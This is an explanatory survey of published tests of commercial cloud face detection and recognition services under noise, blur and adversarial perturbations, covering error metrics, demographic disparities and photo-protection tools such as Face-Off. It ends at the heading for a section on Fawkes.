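# Commercial face detection and recognition services under perturbed images: what tests have measured

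## How cloud face services work and how their errors are counted

A cloud face service is software on a vendor's servers that receives a photograph over the internet and returns information about the faces in it. Its simplest function is face detection, which finds where the faces are without saying whose they are. Face recognition covers two further tasks. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, and identification searches a stored set of faces for the person in a new image. Customers buy these functions to avoid training their own models. A bank may compare an applicant's selfie with the photo on an identity card, an office may unlock its doors for enrolled staff, and a photo application may only need to draw a box around each face. Researchers have tested services including Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft's Azure Face, Google Cloud Vision and Face++, a product of the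 Chinese company Megvii.

Researchers have tested commercial face services on photographs with ordinary flaws, such as blur, low light or heavy compression, and on photographs altered deliberately to make the software fail. To interpret a result, such as accuracy falling by half, a reader needs to know which function the researchers called, what they counted as an error and which model the vendor was running at the time.

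### From photograph to match

Detection is a required first step for every other Azure Face scenario, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*. The detector returns a bounding box, a rectangle around each face. In an image of up to 1920 by 1080 pixels, Azure finds no face smaller than 36 by 36 pixels, and the minimum grows in proportion for larger images. If the detector misses a face, the service cannot recognise it, but recognition can also fail on a face that was located correctly.

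The landmarks come next. These are the coordinates of points such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Recognition software uses them to align the face, which means rotating, scaling and cropping it so that these points sit at standard positions. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used a public detector called MTCNN to bring every face to 112 by 112 pixels. A face 900 pixels wide in the original photograph therefore shrinks before it reaches the recognition network, as does any fine pattern added to the photograph.

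The network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a vector. Microsoft's word for it is "facial template" and Amazon's is "face vector". Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, describe the aim of training: embeddings of one person should cluster together, well apart from those of other people. One way to get there is the triplet loss, which Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Face-Off*, define over three photographs. Take a photograph x, a second photograph x₁ of the same person and a photograph x₂ of someone else, and write d for the distance between two embeddings. The loss is

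max(0, d(x, x₁)² − d(x, x₂)² + γ),

where γ is a fixed margin. It reaches zero once the stranger's squared distance exceeds that of the same person by at least γ. Training of this kind arranges distances and does not depend on a fixed list of names, so the finished network can also embed people who were absent from its training data. A customer can enrol a new employee by storing one more vector.

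Finally, the service compares embeddings. For verification, it measures how close two embeddings are. For identification, it compares the embedding of the new image, called the probe, with those in the stored reference set, called the gallery. A gallery may hold several photographs of one person, and services can combine them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a rule that averages each person's embeddings and picks the person whose average is nearest to the probe. *Managing face collections, faces, and users*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a related feature that lets customers associate up to 100 stored faces at a time with a single "user vector". AWS recommends this for better accuracy.

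### What each vendor sells

Not every vendor sells the whole chain. The table shows what the three American services offered, according to their mid-2026 documentation.

| Service | Detection | Verification | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | DetectFaces | CompareFaces | SearchFaces, SearchFacesByImage |
| Azure Face | Detect | Verify (needs Microsoft's approval) | Identify (needs Microsoft's approval) |
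| Google Cloud Vision | Face Detection | none | none |

AWS's *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations* divides Amazon Rekognition's functions by whether they store data, and lists DetectFaces and CompareFaces among those that don't. Searching requires a gallery, which Amazon calls a "collection". The customer first fills it using IndexFaces, which detects the faces in each image and stores a vector for each face. SearchFacesByImage then searches the collection for matches to the largest face in a new photograph. CompareFaces compares a face in one image with every face in another. AWS's sample response for CompareFaces gives one score for the detection of a face ("Confidence") and another for the match ("Similarity"), so a test that reports "confidence" for Rekognition may concern only detection.

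Azure Face offers a similar range, but Microsoft restricts who may use it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) announced that from 21 June 2022 customers would have to register and get approval to use Identify and Verify. Existing customers had a year to apply. Microsoft says that detection is still open to anyone, but that it offers recognition only to customers who work directly with its account teams, and only for use cases it has approved. It also lists the face ID, which links a detected face to a later Verify or Identify call, as a restricted feature. An independent laboratory can therefore still test Azure's detector much as it could in 2021, but it needs Microsoft's consent to test the recognition model.

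Google Cloud's *Detect faces* lists boxes, landmarks, confidence ratings and estimates of emotion among the results Cloud Vision returns, and states that the service does not support recognition of specific individuals. Any result for this product on altered faces therefore concerns detection only.

Face++ sells face recognition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested it in 2020 alongside Azure and Rekognition, and in 2025 Kaznacheev and colleagues gave separate call rates for its recognition and detailed landmark functions. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, also sells face recognition through its cloud division.

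### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(u, v), equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some systems use straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length 1, both measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

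Commercial services return scores on their own scales, from 0 to 1 at Azure and from 0 to 100 at Amazon. These scores need not be raw cosines, and they are not probabilities. Microsoft warns that a confidence score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces match. A service declares two faces the same person when their score reaches the match threshold. Azure's Verify call returns a yes or no along with the score. Microsoft's *Face API* documents a default threshold of 0.5 for this call, though callers can apply a different one to the score.

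A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings (real ones have hundreds of dimensions) shows how the threshold affects the result. Let photograph A have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and photograph B the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80. The service declares a match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. The stricter setting produces a false non-match if A and B show the same person, and the looser one produces a false match if they show different people. If someone alters photograph B so that its embedding moves to (1, 0), the similarity drops to 0.60, below both thresholds. A weaker alteration that lowered the similarity only to 0.75 would fail to prevent a match at 0.7. At 0.9 it would count as a success, even though the unaltered pair didn't match at that threshold either. A success rate for such alterations is therefore hard to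 interpret without both the threshold and the results for the unaltered pairs.

At a given threshold, the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the service accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Raising the threshold never increases the false match rate or decreases the false non-match rate. An attacker can try to cause a false non-match by avoiding a match with their own reference photograph, which is called dodging, or a false match by matching someone else's, which is called impersonation.

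Many papers instead report a single verification accuracy, which can mislead. With equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, accuracy equals 1 − (false match rate + false non-match rate) / 2. If a dodging attack makes the service reject every same-person pair while it still correctly rejects 99% of different-person pairs, accuracy is 49.5%. A drop to about 50% can therefore mean that the service no longer recognises anybody, though a reader might think it still works half the time.

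The common measure for identification is rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes for which the most similar face in the gallery belongs to the right person. It involves no threshold, so a probe that scores 0.55 against a photograph of the right person and 0.50 against the most similar stranger counts as a success, even though a service with a threshold of 0.7 would return no candidate. Rank-1 accuracy also depends on the size of the gallery, since each additional person could outscore the right one. Random guessing is right 1 time in 50 with a gallery of 50 people and 1 time in a million with the largest group that Azure's overview page allows, compared with 1 time in 2 for verification on balanced pairs. Percentage-point drops in rank-1 accuracy and verification accuracy are therefore not directly comparable.

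Which side of the comparison is altered also matters. Hussain and colleagues altered one image of each pair for verification. For identification, they altered the probes and left the gallery clean. Altering the gallery photographs and leaving the probe clean is a different test.

Detection needs a different measure because its output is a box. Intersection over union divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. Whether that counts as a correct detection again depends on the threshold. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, averaged their results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box would pass the four lowest and fail the other six. A lower score can therefore mean that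 the detector missed faces or only that its boxes moved. Their datasets had no suitable reference boxes, so they treated each service's output on the unaltered photograph as correct. This isolates the effect of the alteration, as they intended, but a face that the service missed in the unaltered photograph cannot be counted as a miss in the altered one.

### Corruptions and attacks

Dooley and colleagues studied corruptions, which are image changes not designed to fool any model. They used fifteen types from a standard set called ImageNet-C, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation, each at five levels of severity. This produced 75 altered versions of each photograph, made the same way for every service.

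An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model err. Its maker usually limits its size so that people will barely notice it. The most common limit applies to each pixel separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 allows every red, green and blue value in the image to change at once, each by up to 0.03 in either direction. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, so the limit is 0.03 × 255 = 7.65, or about 8 levels.

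This freedom makes such a small change effective. An aligned colour face of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. To a first approximation, the effect of a tiny change on the similarity score is the sum of the effects of changing each value. These effects add up if someone chooses every direction to push the score down, but mostly cancel if the directions are random. In the idealised case where every value matters equally, the computed pattern has √37,632, or about 194, times the typical effect of a random pattern of the same size. Real networks are not linear and the true ratio will differ, but the reasoning explains why a service that tolerates visible grain may still fail on a change that is hard to see.

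Size limits from different papers are not always comparable. Some papers cap the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A uniform shift of 0.03 across the same 37,632 values has a length of about 5.8, so a bound of 0.1 on length is far stricter than a bound of 0.03 per value, even though the number is larger. A cap on pixel values is also only a rough measure of how visible the changes are. Hussain and colleagues added a second penalty during training, based on a network that estimates how different two images look.

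Computing a perturbation requires some knowledge of how the model responds, but commercial services do not release their models. Testers address this in two ways. In a transfer attack, they optimise the image against a surrogate model that they can inspect, then send it to the service in the hope that the effect carries over. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected it to because their surrogates performed the same task as the proprietary models and resembled them. In a query attack, testers send the service one variant at a time and use the returned scores or decisions to improve the next.

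Query attacks cost money and take time. Hussain and colleagues cite two earlier methods that needed at least 1,000 and at least 1,700 queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues collected the vendors' speed limits: 20 calls a minute on Azure's free tier and 10 a second by default on its paid tiers, 25 to 100 a second for Amazon's image functions depending on the region, and about 3 a second for recognition on the entry plans of Face++. At Azure's free rate, 1,700 queries take 85 minutes. At its default paid rate they take under three minutes, so the limits are a real obstacle only for methods that need many thousands of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise a more basic objection for people who want to keep their face out of a database, which is that a query attack may begin by sending the service the photograph they want to protect.

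### What an outside tester cannot see

A tester who sends pictures to a cloud face service gets back bounding boxes and scores, but cannot see the network's architecture, parameters or training data, or the service's preprocessing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat the platform's compression and resizing as a separate problem, because either can damage a perturbation before it reaches the recognition network. If an altered picture has no effect on a service, the network may be more robust or the service may have cropped the picture differently, and the tester cannot tell which from the score.

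Microsoft numbers its Azure Face models and lets the caller choose among them. Its change log dates the newest detection and recognition models (Detection 03 and Recognition 04) to February 2021 and lists no successor to either through March 2026. A caller who does not specify a detection model gets the oldest, detection_01, according to a 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Specify a face detection model*. Two laboratories that tested "Azure" on the same day could therefore have measured different detectors, and readers cannot tell which one a paper tested if it omits the setting.

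At Amazon, the version of the face model depends on the function. A new collection takes the latest model and keeps it. In *Rekognition jobs FaceDetection and FaceSearch return different findings*, a thread on AWS's support forum from around 2020, a customer asked why a detection job and a search job disagreed. The accepted answer attributed this to a recent update to version 5.0, which detection and new collections had adopted automatically while existing collections kept their old version, probably 4.0 in this customer's case. An answer in a later thread, *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*, confirms that searches use the collection's version and that customers can choose whether to re-index their faces under a newer model. Someone who repeats an old identification test will therefore measure the old model again unless they index the photographs in a new collection. Customers can look up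 a collection's version number, but the number alone does not show what Amazon changed.

Release dates are even harder to find. When Dooley and colleagues compared face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, only Microsoft indicated when it had released its model.

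## Noise and blur against cloud face detectors

A tester can check a face detector's robustness without knowing anything about its network by adding noise or blur to a photograph, sending it to the service and seeing whether the service still finds the face. Groups at the University of Washington, the University of Maryland and the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur published such tests of commercial detectors between 2017 and 2022. Each group defined failure differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

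### How much noise hides a face

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Google's service through its demonstration website on 7 April 2017. They mainly used impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise. At a noise density of p, each red, green or blue value in the image has a probability of p/2 of becoming 0, the minimum, and p/2 of becoming 255, the maximum. Otherwise it is unchanged. Impulse noise therefore leaves most values unchanged, whereas an adversarial perturbation with a limit per pixel can change every value, but only slightly.

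For each image, the group started at a noise density of 5% and added 5 percentage points at a time until the service failed. For ordinary photographs, the service failed when it returned completely different labels, such as "Biology" for a teapot. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, it failed at an average density of 14.25%, and a density of 35% was enough to make it fail on every image.

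The 14.25% figure does not apply to faces, which the group tested with 40 portraits from the University of Essex's Faces94 collection, half of women and half of men. They raised the noise until Google no longer found the face, which happened at an average density of 23.8%. The true average is probably a little lower, because a face that disappeared at a density of 21% would have been recorded as 25%. At 23.8%, about 56% of pixels have at least one wrong value (1 − 0.762³) if the three colour values of a pixel change independently, as the formula implies. A person can still see the face, but the noise is obvious.

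Google's face detector kept working at higher noise levels than its labelling system did. This doesn't show that the face detector is more robust in general, because the labelling system has to choose among thousands of categories and a portrait is an easy picture for a face detector.

Hosseini and colleagues reported similar results for Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel value. Enough of it always made the service fail. But enough noise will destroy any picture, so the density at which a detector fails is more informative than whether it eventually fails.

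The researchers then filtered the noisy images before submitting them. For impulse noise, they used a filter that estimates damaged values from neighbouring pixels, and for Gaussian noise, one that smooths out fine detail. Google's service found the faces again and returned the same facial attributes as for the originals. The noisy portraits therefore still contained enough information to find the face, but the detector did not use it. They concluded that Google could improve its service by filtering images first, without retraining any model. They also suggested that filtering could reverse adversarial perturbations, but they had tested only random noise, which is easier to remove because it does not depend on the face or the model.

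### Five million photographs

Dooley and colleagues designed a much larger test to learn which kinds of damage matter most and whether detectors are more likely to miss some people's faces than others, which forty portraits and two kinds of noise cannot show. They used 66,662 clean photographs and 75 corrupted versions of each, for a total of 5,066,312 images. They ran all of them through the Amazon, Azure and Google services and three academic detectors (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) that had published code and ranked near the top of WIDER FACE, a public benchmark for face detection.

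The photographs came from four datasets:

- Adience (14,919 images) has cropped photographs with one face in the centre.
- UTKFace (22,105) also has one main subject per image.
- The Casual Conversations Dataset, or CCD (21,444), consists of videos that Facebook released of actors who had consented to take part. The researchers extracted one frame from each.
- MIAP (8,194), from Google, has whole scenes, sometimes with several people.

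To keep the largest groups from dominating, the researchers took at most 1,500 images from any combination of demographic labels.

The fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions are computer-generated imitations of real image damage. Zoom blur imitates the effect of a camera moving quickly towards its subject, glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass, and shot noise imitates the graininess that comes from light arriving in discrete particles. Elastic transforms stretch or shrink small regions of the image. The set also includes Gaussian and impulse noise, two other kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

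According to the paper, the experiments took place in July 2021. For Azure, the researchers chose detection_03, then five months old, because Microsoft described it as the best of its models on small, blurry and side-on faces. The Azure results may not hold for customers who keep the default, detection_01. They may be less out of date than the results for the other services, though, because Microsoft had listed no newer detector by March 2026.

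A preprint from the year before, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021), covers only the three commercial services and dates the calls to 19–29 May 2021. The two papers list the same numbers of images and the same total cost, $17,507.55, so they probably analyse the same responses. They score those responses differently, and comparing the two scores helps show what went wrong.

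### Counting faces and comparing boxes

In the 2021 preprint, an error is any case where a service finds a different number of faces in the corrupted image than in the clean one. A missing or extra face therefore counts as an error, but a shifted bounding box does not.

The 2022 paper compares the boxes themselves, using average precision over the ten overlap thresholds. Suppose a photograph contains one face, and after corruption the detector draws a box of the right size but 10% of its width too far to the right. The overlap is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, which passes seven of the ten thresholds, so the photograph scores 0.7.

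The dataset would score 0.7 if every box moved this way, or if the detector stopped detecting 30% of the faces and drew all the other boxes exactly as before. The first detector could still be usable in a photo application, but the second probably would not be. A box that is centred correctly but 10% too wide and 10% too tall also scores 0.7, because its overlap is 1/1.21 = 0.83.

Both papers use the service's output on the clean photograph as the reference, so their scores measure stability, which does not guarantee accuracy. A detector loses points if it finds a face in the corrupted version that it missed in the clean one. Under the 2021 count, a detector that never found any faces would have a perfect record because its output would never change.

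The researchers partly checked their face count against human judgement by drawing boxes by hand on 772 images. They found a correlation of 0.91 between errors in the count and precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. That threshold is lenient, so the check provides little evidence about the small shifts that lower the 2022 score.

### How the three services compared

The 2022 paper shows average precision for each service only in a chart. As a group, the commercial detectors beat the academic ones on every dataset, but MogFace, an academic detector, beat all three commercial ones on UTKFace. No detector was clearly the best overall within either group.

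*Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), an intermediate preprint, reports average scores on Adience of 87.6% for Azure, 86.2% for Google and 82.5% for Amazon. Among the academic detectors, MogFace scored 92.8%, YOLO5Face 71.7% and TinaFace 54.9%. On MIAP, the commercial services scored between 82% and 86% and the academic detectors between 70% and 77%. The preprint describes these scores as precision calculated for each image and then averaged, so they are not the ten-threshold score in the later paper.

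MogFace came out in late 2021, after the researchers had tested the commercial services, so its lead may simply reflect newer technology. The researchers also suggest in their preprint that the published version of MogFace may have been trained on Adience and UTKFace images, although its developers describe using only WIDER FACE.

The face counts from 2021 show how much the ranking of the services depends on the photographs. In a statistical model that accounted for corruption type and demographic labels, Azure's odds of a changed count on Adience were 0.63 times Amazon's. On CCD, Azure's odds were 1.9 times Amazon's and Google's were 2.1 times Amazon's. Amazon did worst on the cropped faces of Adience and best on the video frames of CCD. The only consistent pattern was that Google did worse than Azure on all four datasets. A customer choosing a service from these results would need to know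 which dataset most resembled their own pictures.

### The hardest corruptions

The table shows which corruptions lowered average precision least and most in the 2022 paper.

| Dataset | | Amazon | Azure | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | Easiest | Brightness | Brightness | Pixelation |
| | Hardest | Impulse noise | Shot noise | Snow |
| CCD | Easiest | Glass blur | Glass blur | Glass blur |
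| | Hardest | Zoom blur | Zoom blur | Zoom blur |
| MIAP | Easiest | Brightness | Glass blur | JPEG compression |
| | Hardest | Zoom blur | Zoom blur | Zoom blur |
| UTKFace | Easiest | Brightness | Brightness | JPEG compression |
| | Hardest | Elastic transform | Elastic transform | Elastic transform |

Blur is too broad a category to be useful here, because on CCD every detector did best on glass blur and worst on zoom blur among the fifteen corruptions.

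Zoom blur also changed the number of faces that the services found. On CCD, the odds of a changed count were about five times as high under zoom blur as under frost, the next worst corruption. Dooley and colleagues put the error rate of Amazon's service on this dataset at 43% under zoom blur. The average error rate across all fifteen corruptions and all three services was only about 9%, so a low average can include a corruption that makes one service unreliable.

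On UTKFace, whether noise or elastic transforms did more harm depended on the score. All three services had their lowest average precision under elastic transforms, which stretch parts of the picture. But across the three services, the odds of a changed face count were 2.4 times as high under shot noise as under elastic transforms. This is likely because elastic transforms mostly moved or resized the boxes around faces, while noise more often made the services miss faces or find extra ones.

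On Adience, the odds that Google's detector would return a changed face count were almost seven times as high under snow as under Gaussian noise. For Amazon and Azure, the odds under snow were about a third and a fifth, respectively, of those under Gaussian noise. The 2021 preprint suggests that Google might reduce noise in images before analysing them, as Hosseini and colleagues had recommended four years earlier, but this is a guess that outside testers cannot check. Such a filter would probably help less against snow, since flakes and streaks cover more than isolated pixels.

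### Age, gender presentation, skin type and lighting

Dooley and colleagues also compared groups of people and found that all six detectors were less stable on the oldest group than on middle-aged people in all four datasets. Corruptions affected masculine-presenting people more in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and feminine-presenting people more in four, with no difference in one. On CCD, the only dataset with labels for skin type and lighting, all six detectors were less stable on people with darker skin, and all but YOLO5Face were less stable on dimly lit images.

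The 2021 face counts show the size of these differences more clearly. The table shows how often the number of detected faces changed, averaged over the three commercial services and all corruptions.

| Comparison | Dataset | Changed count |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine / feminine presentation | Adience | 19.8% / 18.8% |
| | MIAP | 15.4% / 13.7% |
| | CCD | 9.6% / 8.9% |
| | UTKFace | about 9.0% for both |
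| Darker / lighter skin | CCD | 9.7% / 8.5% |
| Dim / bright lighting | CCD | 12.5% / 7.8% |

Lighting made the largest difference in this table, at 4.7 percentage points. The difference between darker and lighter skin was 1.2 points overall but larger in some groups. Among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, the detectors made 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned people. The gap between skin types was smaller in dim light than in bright light, and in the 2022 scores it disappeared in dim light. But the detectors did worse for almost everyone in those conditions, so the smaller gap does not mean they worked better for people with darker skin.

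The odds of a changed count were 33% to 46% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest, depending on the dataset. If the error rate for the youngest group were 9%, 38% higher odds would mean about 12% for the oldest. The preprint gives a much larger figure, 145%, for Amazon on MIAP alone. VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* reported that Amazon's detector was 145% more likely to make an error on the oldest people. In the same article, Tracy Pizzo Frey of Google Cloud called the study "a great example of a novel assessment" and said that Google welcomed such tests.

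The result for gender presentation surprised the researchers, since earlier audits of face analysis had found more errors on women. They wondered whether hair might explain it by making the head take up more of the picture, but had no data to test this. The earlier audits also used a different measure, which was whether a service labelled a clean photograph correctly. A detector could miss more women's faces in clean photographs and still be less stable on men's faces when the images are perturbed.

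The other comparisons have the same limitation. The skin-type figures, for example, could understate the difference in how often people go undetected in poor photographs, because they leave out faces that a service had already missed in the clean ones. Measuring that difference directly would require demographic labels and human-drawn boxes on the clean images.

The commercial services were not generally fairer than the academic detectors, whose published training methods included no steps to reduce demographic differences. Commercial services had the largest gaps for skin type and lighting, and an academic detector had the largest age gap on three of the four datasets.

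### Lost faces and wrong labels

In 2021, face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ located faces and also estimated each person's age and gender and whether they were smiling. Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, tested how image filters affected these estimates. They called the test an "adversarial audit", but they used standard filters from GIMP, a free image editor, rather than changes optimised against a model.

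The study's RGB filter adds random colour noise, like the grain of an old photograph, and its spread filter swaps pixels with others nearby. The study applied both to CelebSet, which has 1,600 face images of 80 celebrities at 128 by 128 pixels, and to 7,000 images from FairFace at 224 by 224 pixels. The RGB noise was strong enough at higher settings that, according to the study, people could not recognise the images either. The table shows in how many images each service still found a face.

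| Dataset | Service | Unaltered | Spread filter | RGB noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSet (1,600) | Amazon | 1,600 | 1,549 | 20 |
| | Face++ | 1,600 | 1,534 | 318 |
| | Microsoft | 1,590 | 1,552 | 683 |
| FairFace (7,000) | Amazon | 6,903 | 6,855 | 6,229 |
| | Face++ | 6,918 | 6,764 | 2,461 |
| | Microsoft | 5,717 | 5,647 | 2,163 |

The spread filter hardly affected detection. RGB noise sharply reduced detection for some combinations of service and dataset but not for others. At the same noise setting, Amazon found a face in just over 1% of the CelebSet images, the lowest rate of the three services, but in 89% of the FairFace images, by far the highest. Image size may partly explain the difference, since CelebSet's images have only about a third as many pixels, but the datasets also differ in other ways and the audit did not test size separately.

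Microsoft found only 5,717 faces in the unaltered FairFace images, missing 18% of them even though each shows nothing but a face. The choice of model may have contributed to the misses. According to the Maryland group, detection_01 returned age and gender estimates but detection_03 did not. Jaiswal and colleagues collected both estimates, so they must have used a different Azure detector than the Maryland group did.

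The audit's main results are accuracy figures for gender, age and smiles, which combine failures to find a face with wrong labels. On CelebSet with RGB noise, the paper gives Amazon a gender accuracy of 1.5%, though guessing between two labels would be right about half the time. Amazon found a face in only 20 of the 1,600 images, or 1.25%. The two figures differ slightly, but they are close enough to show that missed faces were counted as wrong labels.

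By a rough calculation from the face counts, nearly all of Microsoft's drop in gender accuracy under RGB noise came from missed faces rather than wrong gender labels. On the clean FairFace images, it found a face in 82% of images and its gender accuracy was about 80%, so it correctly labelled about 98% of the faces it found. With RGB noise, it found a face in only 31% of images and its accuracy fell by 51 percentage points to about 29%, but it still correctly labelled about 92% of the faces it found.

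On FairFace, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, Amazon still found most of the noisy faces, but its gender accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Its accuracy on the clean images was at most 98.6%, the share in which it found a face, so on the noisy images it gave the correct gender for at most about two-thirds of the faces it found. Amazon's accuracy for East Asian men was 73.6 points below its accuracy for the highest-scoring group, who were women. It may have labelled most noisy faces as female, which would produce high accuracy for women and low accuracy for men.

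The researchers also applied a filter that imitates newspaper printing, by turning the image into dots, to the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 high-resolution portraits. Amazon and Microsoft found a face in every filtered portrait, so the drop of at least 40 points in Amazon's gender accuracy came entirely from wrong labels. Its accuracy gap between its best and worst groups, white women and Black men, was 72 points, compared with a largest gap of about 8 points on the original portraits. Face++ found a face in only 423 of the filtered portraits, so its gap of 93 points between Latino men and Black women may include missed faces as well as wrong labels. Microsoft's largest gap was under 12 points.

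On CelebSet, RGB noise increased Microsoft's largest gender-accuracy gap from 1 point to 36, with accuracy highest for white women and lowest for Black men and women. Microsoft detected fewer than half of the noisy faces. If it labelled the detected faces as reliably as it had on FairFace, most of this gap must come from Black faces that it failed to detect. The gap is far larger than the 1.2-point difference by skin type in the Maryland face counts. But the Maryland figure averages many mild and severe corruptions over three services, while the CelebSet figure comes from a single strong filter, small pictures and an Azure model other than detection_03. Detection rates can also differ more between groups when a detector misses about half of all faces than when it misses very few.

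The Maryland group also found that gender labels were less stable than detection. Amazon gave the wrong gender for 9.1% of the clean CCD images and 21.6% of the corrupted ones, and the average error in its age estimates rose from 5.9 years to 8.3. For every type of corruption, gender errors were more common than errors in the number of faces. A test that reports only these labels can therefore make a detector look more fragile than it is.

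## Photo-protection tools tested on Azure, Rekognition and Face++

The random noise that hid faces from Google's detector in 2017 was plainly visible. People who want to post pictures of themselves without becoming searchable by face need a less visible change. From 2018 onwards, three American research groups built tools for this purpose and tested them on commercial services: Face-Off (University of Wisconsin–Madison), Fawkes (University of Chicago) and LowKey (University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy). Each tool alters a photograph so that the recognition network computes an embedding unlike those of the person's other photographs. The tools are not designed to hide the face from the detector.

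### How the tools move an embedding

The tools differ in their details, but all build on the same optimisation problem:

maximise D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over δ, subject to |δ| ≤ ρ.

Here x is the photograph, δ is the change to its pixels, f is a surrogate network, D is the distance between two embeddings and ρ is the limit on the size of the change. The software solves the problem in steps. At each step, it calculates how every pixel value affects the distance and changes the values slightly to increase it. To affect a commercial service, the tools rely on transfer, meaning that changes computed on the surrogate also work on the service's own model.

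An alteration should transfer from the surrogate to the service if the two networks give similar distances between a photograph and the person's average embedding. Suppose these distances never differ by more than e for any photograph. Then an alteration that increases the distance by r on the surrogate increases it by at least r − 2e on the service. If r = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the distance on the service grows by at least 0.6, but if e = 0.5, the lower bound is −0.2, so the distance may not grow at all.

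Chandrasekaran and colleagues derived a similar bound for Face-Off, but theirs compares the two networks' embeddings directly. Their example networks produce embeddings of 128 and 512 numbers, which cannot be compared that way, so their bound is best read as an intuition. An outside tester also cannot measure e for a commercial service, and e is probably larger on altered photographs than on ordinary ones because the optimisation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate.

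### Face-Off, 2018 and 2020

Face-Off is for people who upload photographs to a social network that already holds tagged pictures of them. The tool finds the face, shrinks it to the surrogate model's input size and computes the perturbation. It then enlarges the perturbation and adds it to the face in the original photograph. The researchers left face detection working so that features such as face enhancement would still function.

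The tool alters a photograph to increase its average distance from all the person's other photographs. The researchers found that this worked better than moving it away from the person's average embedding. A second version moves the photograph towards pictures of a chosen other person.

The tool can then multiply the perturbation δ by a factor α, which gives x + αδ. With a factor of 2, a pixel change of 3 brightness levels becomes 6. This takes almost no computing time, unlike a longer optimisation, but the larger perturbation exceeds the original limit and is easier to see. In surveys with 423 participants, people who cared more about privacy accepted stronger alterations.

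In August 2018, the group altered photographs of Matt Damon to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio and used each service to compare them with the originals. The group rescaled all confidence scores to a range of 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as a match. With the Carlini–Wagner method, a standard way of computing perturbations, the score fell below 0.5 once the perturbation's length reached about 4.5 on Rekognition, 6 on Azure and 12 on Face++. Beyond a certain point, amplifying the perturbation further lowered the scores only slowly. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the lengths refer to the surrogate's input of 112 by 96 pixels, they correspond to typical brightness changes of about 6, 9 and 17 levels out of 256.

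The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the two photographs differed only by the perturbation, and a different photograph of Damon would have started with a lower score. But the result comes from one pair of celebrities, and a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on every service. Face++ sets its match threshold dynamically, so the larger perturbation it required may partly reflect its scoring scale.

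A second test used six celebrities in all 30 pairings of source and target, and measured how often a service's three best matches for the altered photograph included the right person. The table gives the range across three settings of each optimisation method. The second method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is also standard.

| Method | Amplification | Face++ | Azure | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
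| Carlini–Wagner | 1.8 | 96–100% | 76–80% | 95% |
| | 5.0 | 46–58% | 8–20% | 45–55% |
| | 6.6 | 32–40% | 6–12% | 35–40% |
| PGD | 1.8 | 80–95% | 70–75% | 85–90% |
| | 5.0 | 0–20% | 0–5% | 60–70% |
| | 6.6 | 0% | 0% | 20–40% |

Azure was the easiest service to mislead in this test. Rekognition had needed the smallest perturbation in the Damon comparison, but here it was the most resistant to PGD. The group used a different surrogate and a different measure in each test, so neither test gives a general ranking of the three services.

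In August 2020, the researchers sent the photographs from August 2018 to the services again. The alterations still worked on all three, though to varying degrees, and the researchers concluded that the vendors had not added defences against such images. However, the vendors may have made changes in those two years that did not stop the alterations from working. Azure also keeps older models available, so the second test may have used the same model as the first.

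The researchers suggested that vendors might hold back from adversarial training, a defence in which a network is trained partly on altered photographs, because it can reduce accuracy on clean ones. They trained a network on photographs of 50 people, half of them altered. On one test set, its accuracy on altered photographs rose from 41.5% to 48.6%, but its accuracy on clean ones fell from 60.1% to 48.2%. A vendor whose customers mostly submit ordinary photographs would be reluctant to accept that loss. However, the network was small and inaccurate by commercial standards, and on another dataset the loss was only about two percentage points.

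### Fawkes, 2020

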